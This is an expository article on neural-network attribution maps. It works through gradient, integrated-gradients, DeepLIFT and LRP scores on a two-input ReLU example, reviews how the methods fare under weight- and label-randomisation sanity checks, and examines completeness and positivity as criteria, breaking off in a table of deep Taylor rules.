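# Completeness and positivity of attribution maps, and whether they explain which methods pass randomisation tests

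## Attribution maps and the tests that randomise a network

An attribution map gives each feature of an input a score for how much it contributed to a neural network's output. In an image classifier, the features are usually pixels and the output is usually a logit, the network's raw score for one class before conversion to probabilities. People usually see the map as a heat map laid over the image, and much of the literature calls it a saliency map. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a doctor who learns something about a network's strengths and weaknesses by seeing which part of a scan led to its recommendation.

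Dozens of methods compute these scores, and their results disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A trained network comes with no ground-truth attribution that could settle such a disagreement. Researchers have instead judged methods by the formal properties of their scores, and by experiments that damage the network and record whether the map changes. It is not obvious how these two kinds of judgement relate.

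### The methods on a two-input network

A network small enough to work by hand makes the definitions concrete. Let

$$f(a,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2a - b),$$

where ReLU (rectified linear unit) returns its argument when the argument is positive and zero otherwise. At the input (3, 2) the argument is 6 − 2 = 4, so the output is 4. An attribution map for this input is a pair of numbers, one for *a* and one for *b*.

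The simplest candidate is the gradient. Each feature's score is the derivative of the output with respect to that feature, $\partial f/\partial x_i$, which is the rate at which the output moves when that feature alone moves a little. Here the gradient is (2, −1). Raise *a* by 0.1 and the output rises by 0.2; raise *b* by 0.1 and it falls by 0.1. SmoothGrad takes a map $E$ (typically the gradient) and averages it over $N$ copies of the input with random noise $g_i$ added:

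$$E_{\mathrm{SG}}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E(x + g_i).$$

SmoothGrad is designed to remove speckle from gradient maps. In the small network, modest noise never switches the ReLU off, so SmoothGrad returns (2, −1) again.

A gradient can mislead because it describes the function only close to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*), which rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, even though only *x* could have raised the output. Several alternatives therefore take into account the size of the feature, or how the output changed between some starting point and its present value.

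Gradient times input needs the least computation of these methods. It multiplies each feature's value by the output's derivative with respect to that feature, $x_i \cdot \partial f/\partial x_i$. On the example, it gives (3 × 2, 2 × −1) = (6, −2), and the two scores sum to the output, 4. The usual citation is *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016).

Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, needs a baseline: a reference input $x'$, often all zeros (a black image), that stands for the absence of the features. The method walks in a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance each feature travelled:

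$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

For the flat function above, with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average slope is ½, so *x* gets a score of 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the full rise in the output. In the two-input network with a zero baseline, the gradient is (2, −1) along the whole path, so the scores are again (6, −2).

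Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, describe DeepLIFT, which also compares the input with a reference but needs no integral. It records the difference between each neuron's activation on the input and on the reference, then passes that difference backwards. At a linear step, each input receives its weight times its own difference. At a ReLU, under the paper's Rescale rule, the method multiplies by the change in the ReLU's output divided by the change in its input. In the example, the linear step gives 6 and −2. The ReLU's input and output both change by 4, so the multiplier is 1 and the map is (6, −2).

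Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) comes from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. It starts with the output score and shares it out among the neurons of the layer below, then shares those amounts out in turn until it reaches the input. As *What is relevant in a text document?* puts the principle, the relevance in every layer should sum to the class score. LRP is a family, because there are several rules for the sharing. The common ε-rule, in the form that *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* gives, is

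$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j} + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}\big)}\,R_j,$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the amount neuron *i* adds to the total arriving at neuron *j*, and ε is a number that keeps the denominator away from zero. With ε near zero the example has 4 units of relevance to share, contributions of 6 and −2, and a total of 4. So *a* receives (6/4) × 4 = 6, and *b* receives −2.

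The four methods produce the same map partly because the example has no bias term (a constant added inside the ReLU). Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, note an earlier result that in ReLU networks without biases, and with a zero baseline, the ε-rule and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule both reduce to gradient times input. Adding a bias can make the maps differ. For ReLU(2*a* − *b* − 1), the output at (3, 2) is 3, and gradient times input is still (6, −2). Integrated gradients gives (4.5, −1.5) because the ReLU is off for the first quarter of the path, and DeepLIFT gives the same result. Real image classifiers have biases, so the equivalence is only approximate for them, but it explains why these methods tend to behave alike in experiments.

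Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient by the usual backward pass, except that at every ReLU it sets the backward signal to zero if that signal is negative, as well as where the ReLU was off in the forward pass. In the example, the only ReLU is on and the signal reaching it is +1, so the map is (2, −1), the same as the gradient. If the output is instead 10 − ReLU(2*a* − *b*), the gradient becomes (−2, 1), but the signal reaching the ReLU is −1, so Guided Backpropagation discards it and the map is (0, 0). Shrikumar and colleagues object that the method can fail in this way to highlight features that count against the output. Guided Backpropagation discards negative signals at the ReLUs and not at the input, so a negative weight in the first layer can still produce a negative score, such as the −1 for *b* in the first example.

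Grad-CAM applies only to convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image and store each filter's responses in a grid, the feature map. It takes the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer, weights each one by the average gradient of the logit $S$ over its $Z$ positions, adds them up, and keeps the positive part:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

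The Grad-CAM map is a coarse blob over part of the photograph. Guided Grad-CAM sharpens it by multiplying it, pixel by pixel, with the Guided Backpropagation map. Neither method applies to the two-input network, which has no convolutional layer.

### Replacing the weights, or shuffling the labels

A map that explains what a network has learned should depend on that learning. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested for this dependence with two experiments in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

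In the parameter randomisation test, the experimenter computes a map for a trained network, replaces some or all of the network's weights with random numbers, computes the map again for the same image, and compares the two maps. A large change means the method depends on the weights. If the maps remain similar, the method cannot help with any task that depends on the particular weights, such as debugging a network.

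Adebayo and colleagues randomised network weights in two ways. Cascading randomisation starts at the output layer and works towards the input, randomising one more layer or block at a time until the whole network is random. Layer-by-layer randomisation (also called independent randomisation) replaces the weights of one layer and keeps the trained weights in all the others, which isolates how much the map depends on that layer. They drew the new weights from a truncated normal distribution and report identical results with a uniform distribution.

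In the label randomisation test, the experimenter shuffles the training labels instead of randomising the weights. A picture of a shoe may then be labelled "shirt". The experimenter trains a new network of the same design on this data, which a large network can memorise. Adebayo and colleagues trained their networks until they matched the shuffled labels on more than 95 per cent of the training images, but on new images the networks did no better than guessing. The experimenter then compares maps from this network with maps from one trained on the true labels, using the same test images. A method that gives similar maps for both is insensitive to the relation between images and labels, which only the network trained on the true labels could learn.

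The main network was Inception v3, a large image classifier already trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The team randomised it block by block in 17 stages, changing the biases and normalisation variables as well as the filters. They also used a small convolutional network and a fully connected network on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes), and ran the label test only on these smaller networks. Some illustrations come from an Inception v4 network trained to estimate children's age from bone X-rays.

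Two maps can resemble each other in more than one respect, and the team used four measures of similarity:

- Spearman rank correlation of the signed scores. It orders all pixels from most negative to most positive in each map and measures how well the orders agree.
- Spearman rank correlation of the absolute values, which orders pixels by the size of their scores and ignores whether they are positive or negative.
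- The structural similarity index (SSIM), a standard measure from image processing that compares local patterns of brightness and contrast.
- The correlation between the two maps' histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which summarise the directions of edges in each part of a picture.

The last two measures suit natural photographs, and the team applied them only to the ImageNet maps. As a baseline, the team also compared real attribution maps with maps of random Gaussian noise. Over 50 ImageNet validation images, the average similarity was within 0.005 of zero on every measure, for the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. A clearly positive value therefore indicates more similarity than chance would produce.

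Unlike the signed rank correlation, the unsigned one ignores whether each score is positive or negative, so it can miss important changes in a map. Suppose a four-pixel map has scores (4, −3, 2, −1) before randomisation and (4, 3, −2, −1) after it. The signed correlation is only 0.2, but the unsigned one is 1 because each score has kept its size. A heat map coloured by size would also look the same before and after, even though the second pixel has changed from strong evidence against the class to strong evidence for it.

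### Which maps changed

Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed once randomisation began, and were clearly different from the originals by the time much of the network was random. Sarpong and Commey also list SmoothGrad among the methods that pass both tests.

Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps barely changed under randomisation. The outlines of the object remained as successive layers were randomised from the top down, and randomising single layers also made little difference. The clearest example uses an Inception v4 trained to estimate age from X-rays. Adebayo and colleagues print its Guided Backpropagation map next to the map of a network with completely random weights, and the two are virtually indistinguishable. A radiologist could not tell from the second map that the network behind it was unable to estimate age. Guided Grad-CAM maps barely changed even though one of the method's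 two factors, Grad-CAM, does respond to randomisation. Their pixel-level detail comes from the other factor, Guided Backpropagation, which evidently dominates the visible result.

Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in a picture. An edge detector uses no network or training data, but its output closely resembles some attribution maps. A viewer who already knows what the photograph shows will easily mistake the highlighted outline of a bird for the reason the network classified the image as a bird.

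For gradient times input and integrated gradients, the signed rank correlation fell to about zero as soon as the top layers were randomised. But the bird was still visible in the maps after several blocks of randomisation, and the unsigned rank correlation, SSIM and the HOG measure stayed high. Randomisation had scrambled which pixels counted for the class and which against it, but large scores remained in roughly the same places.

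Later experiments found the same pattern. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) repeated the cascade on an Inception network, using a different scheme to draw the random weights. The rank correlation for integrated gradients was close to zero after the first layer and stayed there, but the maps continued to show the structure of the image. Gupta and Arora randomised VGG-19, another ImageNet classifier. The gradient-times-input map still showed the bird whichever single layer they randomised, and also after several blocks of cascading randomisation. LRP maps on the related VGG-16 showed the same behaviour. For the label test, Gupta and Arora trained a version of AlexNet on MNIST with shuffled labels to better than 98 per cent accuracy, and the gradient-times-input map of a handwritten 3 was still recognisably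 a 3.

Published accounts differ on whether these methods pass. Kokhlikyan and colleagues describe integrated gradients as failing on images. Gupta and Arora likewise treat gradient times input as failing, and propose a modified version to fix it. Sarpong and Commey, citing the same 2018 experiments, record a pass for both methods on both tests. The data are not in dispute. The methods pass if judged by the signed correlation, but fail if judged by the picture or the unsigned correlation. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (2022) objects that dropping the sign may have skewed the results for methods whose signs carry meaning. Until that is settled, it seems best to report the signed result separately from the visual or unsigned result for these methods, and to reserve an unqualified "changed" or "unchanged" for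 methods on which the measures agree.

| Method | Map at (3, 2) | Response to randomisation on images |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, −1) | Changes |
| SmoothGrad | (2, −1) | Changes, according to Sarpong and Commey |
| Grad-CAM | not applicable | Changes |
| Gradient times input | (6, −2) | Signed ranking changes, picture persists |
| Integrated gradients | (6, −2) | Signed ranking changes, picture persists |
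| LRP (ε-rule) | (6, −2) | A pass for Sarpong and Commey; picture persists for LRP in Gupta and Arora |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale rule) | (6, −2) | A pass on the parameter test for Sarpong and Commey |
| Guided Backpropagation | (2, −1) | Barely changes |
| Guided Grad-CAM | not applicable | Barely changes |

Adebayo and colleagues wrote that a method which fails their tests is inadequate for tasks that depend on the model or the data. They hoped that others would treat the tests as a step towards more rigorous evaluation rather than as a verdict on existing methods. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) applies such a test to a new group of methods. It replaces the last three fully connected layers of VGG-16 with Gaussian noise and finds that this has a largely insignificant effect on the relevance propagated by SplitLRP, one of those methods. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), an audit of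 maps for mammography classifiers, uses fully randomised networks as a control, because learned weights cannot cause a gap in map quality that remains after randomisation.

### Two criteria that might explain the split

The formal properties of attribution maps may explain why some methods pass the tests and others fail. Two properties are appealing as conditions on a good explanation. Completeness requires the scores in a map to sum to the output, or to the output minus its value at a baseline. Positivity requires that no score be negative, whatever the input. In the running example, the map (6, −2) has the required sum of 4 but contains a negative score. The map (2, −1) sums to only 1 and also contains a negative score. A map of (4, 0) would have the required sum and no negative scores.

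The hypothesis is that completeness and positivity separate the attribution methods that pass randomisation tests from those that fail. In its strict form, all methods that satisfy the criterion get the same result, and all methods that violate it get the opposite result. The criterion could be completeness alone, positivity alone, or both together, and each version needs to be checked separately. It is not clear in advance which group should pass, though anyone who regards the criteria as marks of a good explanation would expect the maps that satisfy them to pass.

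The idea has some merit. The methods that return (6, −2) on the example are all designed to account for the output, and the ones tested most often produce maps that persist when the trained weights are randomised. Guided Backpropagation discards negative signals at every ReLU, which seems at least related to positivity, and its maps are among the least affected by randomisation.

Sarpong and Commey chart more than two dozen methods against nine axioms, including completeness but not positivity. They put the randomisation results in a separate table because, they argue, those results depend on the implementation, architecture and dataset, whereas whether a method satisfies an axiom depends only on its formula. If they are right, it would be surprising for any axiom to perfectly separate the methods that pass from those that fail. A single pair of methods that match on both completeness and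 positivity but respond differently when the weights are randomised would refute the strict hypothesis that these two properties determine which methods pass.

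## Attributions that add up to the output (completeness)

Write $R_i(x)$ for the score of feature *i*. The simpler version of completeness has no baseline:

$$\sum_i R_i(x) = f(x).$$

The other subtracts the output at a baseline $x'$:

$$\sum_i R_i(x) = f(x) - f(x').$$

The two versions require the same total exactly when the output at the baseline is zero. The running example, ReLU(2*a* − *b*), outputs 0 at the baseline (0, 0), so both versions require the attributions at (3, 2) to sum to 4. Adding a bias of 1 gives ReLU(2*a* − *b* + 1), which outputs 5 at (3, 2) and 1 at (0, 0), so the attributions must sum to 5 under the first version and 4 under the second.

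Sundararajan and colleagues recommend choosing a baseline whose output is close to zero, which for image models usually means a black image. A reader can then ignore the baseline and treat the scores as shares of the output. But some data has no obvious blank input. Lelièvre and Chen (2024), in *Integrated Gradient Correlation*, work with brain scans and point out that a resting brain's activity is rarely zero. They draw baselines at random from the dataset and average the resulting maps, so the scores sum to the output minus the mean output over the baselines.

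*New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues, 2022) uses "completeness" in an unrelated, logical sense. A map is complete if its highest-scoring pixels are enough for the network to give a label nearly its original probability, and sound if those pixels cannot make an unlikely label look likely.

### Where the condition comes from

The oldest version comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley asked in 1953 how a group of players should divide what they earn together. Let $v(S)$ be what a subset $S$ of the players could earn without the rest, with $v(\emptyset) = 0$, and let $N$ be the whole group. Shapley's efficiency axiom requires the players' shares to sum to $v(N)$, the whole group's earnings. Sarpong and Commey explain that only one division satisfies efficiency together with three further axioms: interchangeable players get equal shares, a player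 who never adds anything gets nothing, and shares combine linearly when games do. Each player's share is then the average of what it adds when it joins the group, taken over every order in which the players could join.

This applies to a network if the features are the players and absent features keep their baseline values. In the running example, if *a* arrives first, it raises the output from 0 to 6, and *b* then lowers it to 4. If *b* arrives first, the output stays at 0, since ReLU(−2) = 0, and *a* then raises it to 4. Averaging over the two orders gives scores of 5 for *a* and −1 for *b*. These scores also sum to 4, but they differ from (6, −2).

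Economists later extended the idea to projects whose cost depends on how much each participant demands, which can be any amount, and not just on who takes part. Robert Aumann and Shapley published a rule for such cases in 1974. Its formula is the same as the one for integrated gradients, with demands in place of pixel values, and Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge the connection.

Bach and colleagues arrived at completeness from the structure of the network. Their defining constraint on LRP, that the relevance in every layer sums to the output, is a conservation law:

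$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_{d} R_d^{(l+1)} = \sum_{d} R_d^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_{d} R_d^{(1)}.$$

This is stronger than completeness, which constrains only the last sum. The practical rules satisfy it approximately. With ε = 1, for instance, the ε-rule gives the running example scores of 4.8 and −1.6, which sum to 3.2, 0.8 short of the output of 4. Bach and colleagues use something like a baseline, although none appears in the equation. They assume that an output above zero means yes and one below zero means no, and they want contributions relative to the inputs where the output is exactly zero and the classifier is most uncertain. The two versions of completeness are the same when the baseline is such an input.

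In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues stated the baseline version of completeness as an axiom and noted that the LRP and DeepLIFT papers had already treated it as desirable. They describe it as a check that a method's accounting is reasonably comprehensive.

### Why integrated gradients adds up

The proof follows the output along the straight path from the baseline to the input. Let

$$g(\alpha) = f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big),$$

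so that $g(0) = f(x')$ and $g(1) = f(x)$. By the chain rule, the output changes along the path at the rate

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big).$$

Each term in this sum is one feature's contribution to the change at that moment. Integrating the term from 0 to 1 gives that feature's integrated-gradients score. Integrating the whole sum gives $g(1) - g(0)$, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, so the scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$.

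The fundamental theorem requires a well-behaved function, but a ReLU network has kinks. Sundararajan and colleagues assumed only that the network is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, show that this is not enough. Cantor's staircase is a continuous function that climbs from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the slope gives 0 instead of 1. A more realistic example is max(*x*, *y*), which has no partial derivatives where *x* = *y*. The straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) lies entirely on that line, so the gradient is undefined at every point along it.

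Lerma and Lucas repair the proof with two conditions. The function must be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance its input moves, and it must be differentiable at almost every point of the path. ReLU networks always meet the first condition, and they meet the second unless the path runs along a kink.

In practice, software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at a number of points on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues report using between 20 and 300. With too few points, the scores don't add up to the correct total. For ReLU(2*a* − *b* − 1) at (3, 2), the total should be 3. Averaging the gradient at two points, halfway and the end, gives scores of (6, −2), which sum to 4, because both points miss the part of the path where the ReLU is off. Users can check the approximation with completeness, because they know what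 the total should be and can add points until the scores sum to it.

### Why gradient times input adds up without biases

Gradient times input uses the gradient at a single point, so there is no obvious reason for its scores to sum to anything in particular. In a ReLU network without biases they sum exactly to the output. Gupta and Arora give a proof in two lines. Doubling the input of such a network doubles every sum in the first layer, the ReLUs pass the doubling on, and so does every later layer. The same holds for any positive factor *t*:

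$$f(tx) = t\,f(x).$$

Differentiate both sides with respect to *t*. The right-hand side gives $f(x)$, and the left-hand side, by the chain rule, gives $\sum_i x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$ evaluated at $tx$. Setting *t* = 1 yields

$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i} = f(x).$$

In the running example, f(3*t*, 2*t*) = ReLU(6*t* − 2*t*) = 4*t*. Its derivative with respect to *t* is 4, which equals the sum of the scores, 6 and −2. The argument applies to logits but not to probabilities, because softmax, which turns logits into probabilities, does not scale in this way.

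*Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) uses the same scaling property to show that gradient times input equals integrated gradients with a zero baseline in these networks. The gradient is constant along the line from zero to the input, so averaging it changes nothing. The proof also covers functions that scale with a power of *t*, where the two methods differ by a constant factor. For example, the product $x_1x_2$ quadruples when both inputs double. At (1, 1), gradient times input gives (1, 1), which sums to twice the output, and integrated gradients gives (½, ½). Hesse and colleagues propose removing the biases from ordinary networks to get complete attributions from a single backward pass, and report that this reduces accuracy surprisingly little in the two applications they tried.

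Around almost any input, a ReLU network with biases behaves like a weighted sum of the features plus a constant *c*, which is the combined effect of the biases. The gradient times input scores are the terms of the weighted sum, so they add up to $f(x) - c$. For ReLU(2*a* − *b* − 1) at (3, 2), *c* is −1, and the scores sum to 4 although the output is 3. In a deep network the constant could be large, and it differs from one logit to the next.

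Gupta and Arora checked how much this matters on VGG-19, which has biases. For a randomly selected image, they plotted the sum of the gradient-times-input scores against the logit. The relationship was roughly linear, which they call approximate completeness, up to a scaling factor. They say they have no theory for it.

The finding is useful but fairly weak, because the published plot covers only one image and one network. Allowing a scaling factor also weakens completeness, since a score of 0.3 no longer means 0.3 units of logit. Logits with higher values still get maps with higher totals. A straight line in the plot means that the constant *c* rises or falls roughly linearly with the logit. It would be useful to know why training should produce this relationship and whether it holds in newer architectures.

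### What a known total is good for

Suppose someone multiplies every score in a map by ten. The ranking of the features stays the same, and so does the heat map once its colours are rescaled. Without some further condition there is no telling which set of numbers is right. Completeness settles it, because (60, −20) does not sum to 4 and neither does (−6, 2). *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) puts the point this way: completeness gives the size and sign of a score their meaning. On the similar account in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022), each score can count as a portion of the change in the output because the accounting leaves none of the change out. (If the total happens to be zero, any rescaling still satisfies the equation.)

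Scores that are portions of one total can also be added together, and Lelièvre and Chen rely on this. They trained a network to predict the contrast of a photograph from the brain activity of a person looking at it, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the true values. They use complete attributions to derive a score for each point on the visual cortex, and these scores sum to the correlation. The contribution of a whole brain region is then the sum of the scores at its points. A sum of raw gradients over the same region would be hard to interpret.

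Gupta and Arora need each map to sum to its label's output so that they can compare maps for different labels. If the map for "dog" sums to the dog logit and the map for "cat" sums to the cat logit, a pixel's two scores are in the same units and can be treated as votes for the two labels. Their modified method uses these scores to make the labels compete for each pixel.

How much completeness matters depends on how the model's output is used. Sundararajan and colleagues present it as clearly desirable when the output is used as a number, rather than only to pick the top label. Their example is a model that sets insurance premiums from credit data, where the customer pays the premium and might reasonably want it itemised. Image classifiers are mostly used to pick the top label, and almost all the randomisation experiments use image classifiers.

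### One equation for thousands of scores

An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 scores. Completeness is a single equation, so it leaves 9,999 of them free. A method can satisfy it by dividing the output equally among the pixels, or by giving the whole output to the pixel in the top left corner. A method could also store a drawing of a cat and scale it so that its values sum to the network's output, and this would be complete for every network and every image. Randomising the weights would change only the scale of the drawing, so completeness by itself cannot make a map's pattern depend on what a network has learned.

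A map also does not have to be complete to respond to randomisation. The gradient and Guided Backpropagation are both incomplete, since both return (2, −1) in the running example, but only the gradient passes the randomisation tests. Completeness alone therefore does not separate the methods that pass from those that fail.

Bach and colleagues warned from the start that a decomposition can obey their conservation law without being unique or meaningful, and they constructed one that is clearly wrong. It divides the output in proportion to the absolute size of each feature's contribution. In the running example, the contributions are 6 and −2, so *a* gets 3 and *b* gets 1. The total is correct, but *b* appears to support an output that it reduces.

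Because of this weakness, completeness does not imply Sensitivity(a), although Sundararajan and colleagues, and later Sarpong and Commey, say it does. Sensitivity(a) requires that if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score. This follows from completeness only if the unchanged features score zero. The method that gives everything to the top left pixel is complete, but it violates Sensitivity(a) whenever the changed feature is some other pixel. The implication does hold for integrated gradients, because its formula gives zero to features that stay at their baseline values.

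Reasonable methods also give different scores. Lerma and Lucas illustrate this with the product $x_1x_2$, the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1). Integrated gradients takes the straight path from the baseline to the input, but any smooth rising curve between them also gives a complete map. The score for $x_1$ is the area under the curve and the score for $x_2$ is the area above it. The two areas fill the unit square, so the scores always sum to 1, but the split between them can be almost anything. For min($x_1$, $x_2$) at the input (1, 3), Sundararajan and colleagues note that integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while the Shapley calculation gives ½ to each feature. They call the choice between the two methods somewhat subjective, which seems right.

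The scores also depend on the choice of baseline. Sarpong and Commey compute integrated gradients for the same product at (1, 1) from two baselines. From (0, 0) the scores are (½, ½), and from (1, 0) they are (0, 1), because only the second feature differs between that baseline and the input. The output is zero at both baselines, so both maps sum to 1, and the advice to pick a baseline with an output near zero does not determine which one to use. With a black baseline for images, a black pixel always scores zero, even if the network relies on its being black.

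### Is completeness without a baseline contradictory?

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, make the opposite objection, because they think the usual axioms demand too much. They mainly object to combining completeness with what they call sensitivity, the requirement that a feature which never affects the output always scores zero. If a function depends on a single feature, the two axioms fix the entire map, since every other feature gets zero and the remaining one must get the whole change from the baseline. This is compatible with the complaint that one equation is too weak, because completeness constrains very little without other axioms.

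They also argue that completeness needs a baseline, because without one it contradicts sensitivity. If a function outputs the same non-zero number *c* whatever the input, no feature affects the output, so sensitivity requires every score to be zero. But completeness without a baseline requires the scores to sum to *c*, which is not zero.

The proof is valid, but it needs assumptions beyond completeness, one of which is sensitivity. Without sensitivity there is no contradiction, as an example from Bach and colleagues shows. For a linear function with a bias, they suggest giving each feature its own contribution plus an equal share of the bias. For 2*a* − *b* + 1 at (3, 2), the scores are 6.5 and −1.5, which sum to the output of 5. For a constant function with value *c*, the scores are equal and sum to *c*. The drawback is that features the function ignores also get a share of the bias.

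The other assumption is that the class of models includes a non-zero constant function. ReLU networks without biases output zero when the input is zero, so the only constant they can compute is zero. For these networks, gradient times input satisfies both axioms without a baseline, so there is no contradiction. The result still holds for networks with biases, because they can compute a non-zero constant by setting every weight to zero and keeping a bias on the output.

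The same problem arises for functions that are nearly constant, so making an exception for constant functions would not solve it. For example, the function *f*(*a*, *b*) = 5 + 0.001*a* ignores *b* and outputs 5.001 at *a* = 1. Sensitivity gives *b* a score of zero, so completeness without a baseline gives *a* a score of 5.001, although moving *a* from 0 to 1 changes the output by only 0.001. With a zero baseline, *a* scores 0.001.

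## Attributions that are never negative (positivity)

For an output of 4, completeness allows a map with 1,000 on one pixel and −996 on another. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, added a condition that excludes such maps. They consider a function $f$ whose output is never negative, and define three properties for the maps of a method:

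- Conservative: $\sum_p R_p(x) = f(x)$ for every image $x$, where $p$ runs over the pixels. This is completeness without a baseline.
- Positive: $R_p(x) \ge 0$ for every image and every pixel.
- Consistent: both conservative and positive.

A method can have either of the first two properties without the other. The gradient-times-input map of the running example, (6, −2), is conservative but not positive. Squaring the gradient, an old way of measuring sensitivity, gives (4, 1), which has no negative scores but sums to 5 instead of the output, 4. In a consistent map no score can exceed the output, so each score is a fraction of it between 0 and 1. Gradient times input, by contrast, gives *a* 150 per cent of the output.

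Montavon and colleagues require positivity because they take the output to measure how much of some object is in the image, for instance as a probability or a count, with zero meaning that the object is absent. Positivity then assumes that the model contains no contradictory evidence, so no pixel counts against the object. They use consistency to check whether a method is correct, but they don't think it is enough, since dividing the output equally among all pixels is also consistent.

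### Outputs of zero and below

If the output is zero, a consistent map must be zero everywhere, because non-negative numbers sum to zero only when all of them are zero. When there is no object to detect, Montavon and colleagues prefer such a blank map to one whose positive and negative scores cancel. Gradient times input can produce scores that cancel, such as (6, −6) for the function 2*a* − 3*b* at (3, 2).

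If the output is negative, no consistent map exists, because non-negative numbers cannot sum to a negative one. Montavon and colleagues avoid this problem by considering only functions that never go below zero. But a logit can be negative, and their definitions apply to every image, so a single image with a negative logit prevents any method from being consistent for that logit.

The sign of a logit is also somewhat arbitrary. Adding 10 to every logit of a classifier doesn't change its probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. But it turns a logit of −4 into 6, which makes a consistent map possible. Whether such a map exists therefore depends on an offset that doesn't affect the predictions. Measuring the output relative to a baseline removes the offset, and a complete map without negative scores is then possible whenever the output is at least as high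 for the input as for the baseline.

### From root points to the z-plus rule

Deep Taylor decomposition is the method that Montavon and colleagues designed to produce consistent maps. It relies on the first-order Taylor approximation, which estimates a function near a point from its value and slopes at that point. The point they need is a root point $\tilde{x}$, an input where the output is zero. The approximation is then

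$$f(x) \approx \sum_p \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}(\tilde{x})\,(x_p - \tilde{x}_p),$$

and each term is one pixel's score. In their illustration, the image shows a building, and the root point is the same image with the building blurred. A good root point removes the object and changes little else.

Finding such a point for a whole network means solving a hard optimisation problem for every image. The solution may also be useless. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, recount the worry that a tiny change to an image can alter the output a great deal, so the difference between image and root may be too small to interpret. Montavon and colleagues instead look for a separate root point for each neuron, starting at the output:

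1. Give the output neuron a relevance equal to the output.
2. Take a neuron *j* with relevance $R_j$, and write $R_j$ as a function of the activations $x_i$ in the layer below. If the network has one hidden layer and simply adds up its activations, $R_j$ is the neuron's own activation, $\max(0, \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j)$, with weights $w_{ij}$ and a bias $b_j$ that must be zero or negative.
3. Choose a direction $v$ and move away from $x$ along it until the sum inside the ReLU reaches zero. The point reached is the neuron's root point.
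4. Multiply the distance each input has moved by its weight. This gives input *i* the share $\frac{v_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} v_{i'} w_{i'j}} R_j$.
5. Add up the shares that each input receives from all the neurons above it, and repeat the procedure one layer down.

The choice of direction determines the rule. For the z-plus rule, $v_i$ equals $x_i$ where the weight is positive and zero elsewhere. In other words, shrink all the inputs that excite the neuron by the same proportion, and leave the others alone. Activations are never negative after a ReLU, so shrinking the exciting inputs to nothing leaves only negative contributions and a bias that is at most zero. The sum must therefore reach zero somewhere on the way. Substituting this direction gives

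$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}^+}\,R_j,$$

where $w_{ij}^+$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. For each neuron the fractions are non-negative and sum to one, so no relevance is lost and positive relevance stays positive. Bach and colleagues had already proposed the same formula as one setting of an LRP rule, under the name alpha-1 beta-0.

In the running example, ReLU(2*a* − *b*) at (3, 2), only *a* has a positive weight, so we find the root point by holding *b* at 2 and lowering *a* from 3 until the sum 2*a* − 2 reaches zero. This happens at *a* = 1, so the root point is (1, 2). Between the root point and the input, *a* changes by 2 and has a weight of 2, so it scores 4. Since *b* does not change, it scores 0, and the map is (4, 0).

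Montavon and colleagues derive other rules from other directions. The z-rule uses the direction towards the origin, the w²-rule uses the direction to the nearest root in straight-line distance, and the z-B rule is for pixels with known minimum and maximum values.

| Rule | Root point for (3, 2) | Map |
|---|---|---|
| z-rule | (0, 0) | (6, −2) |
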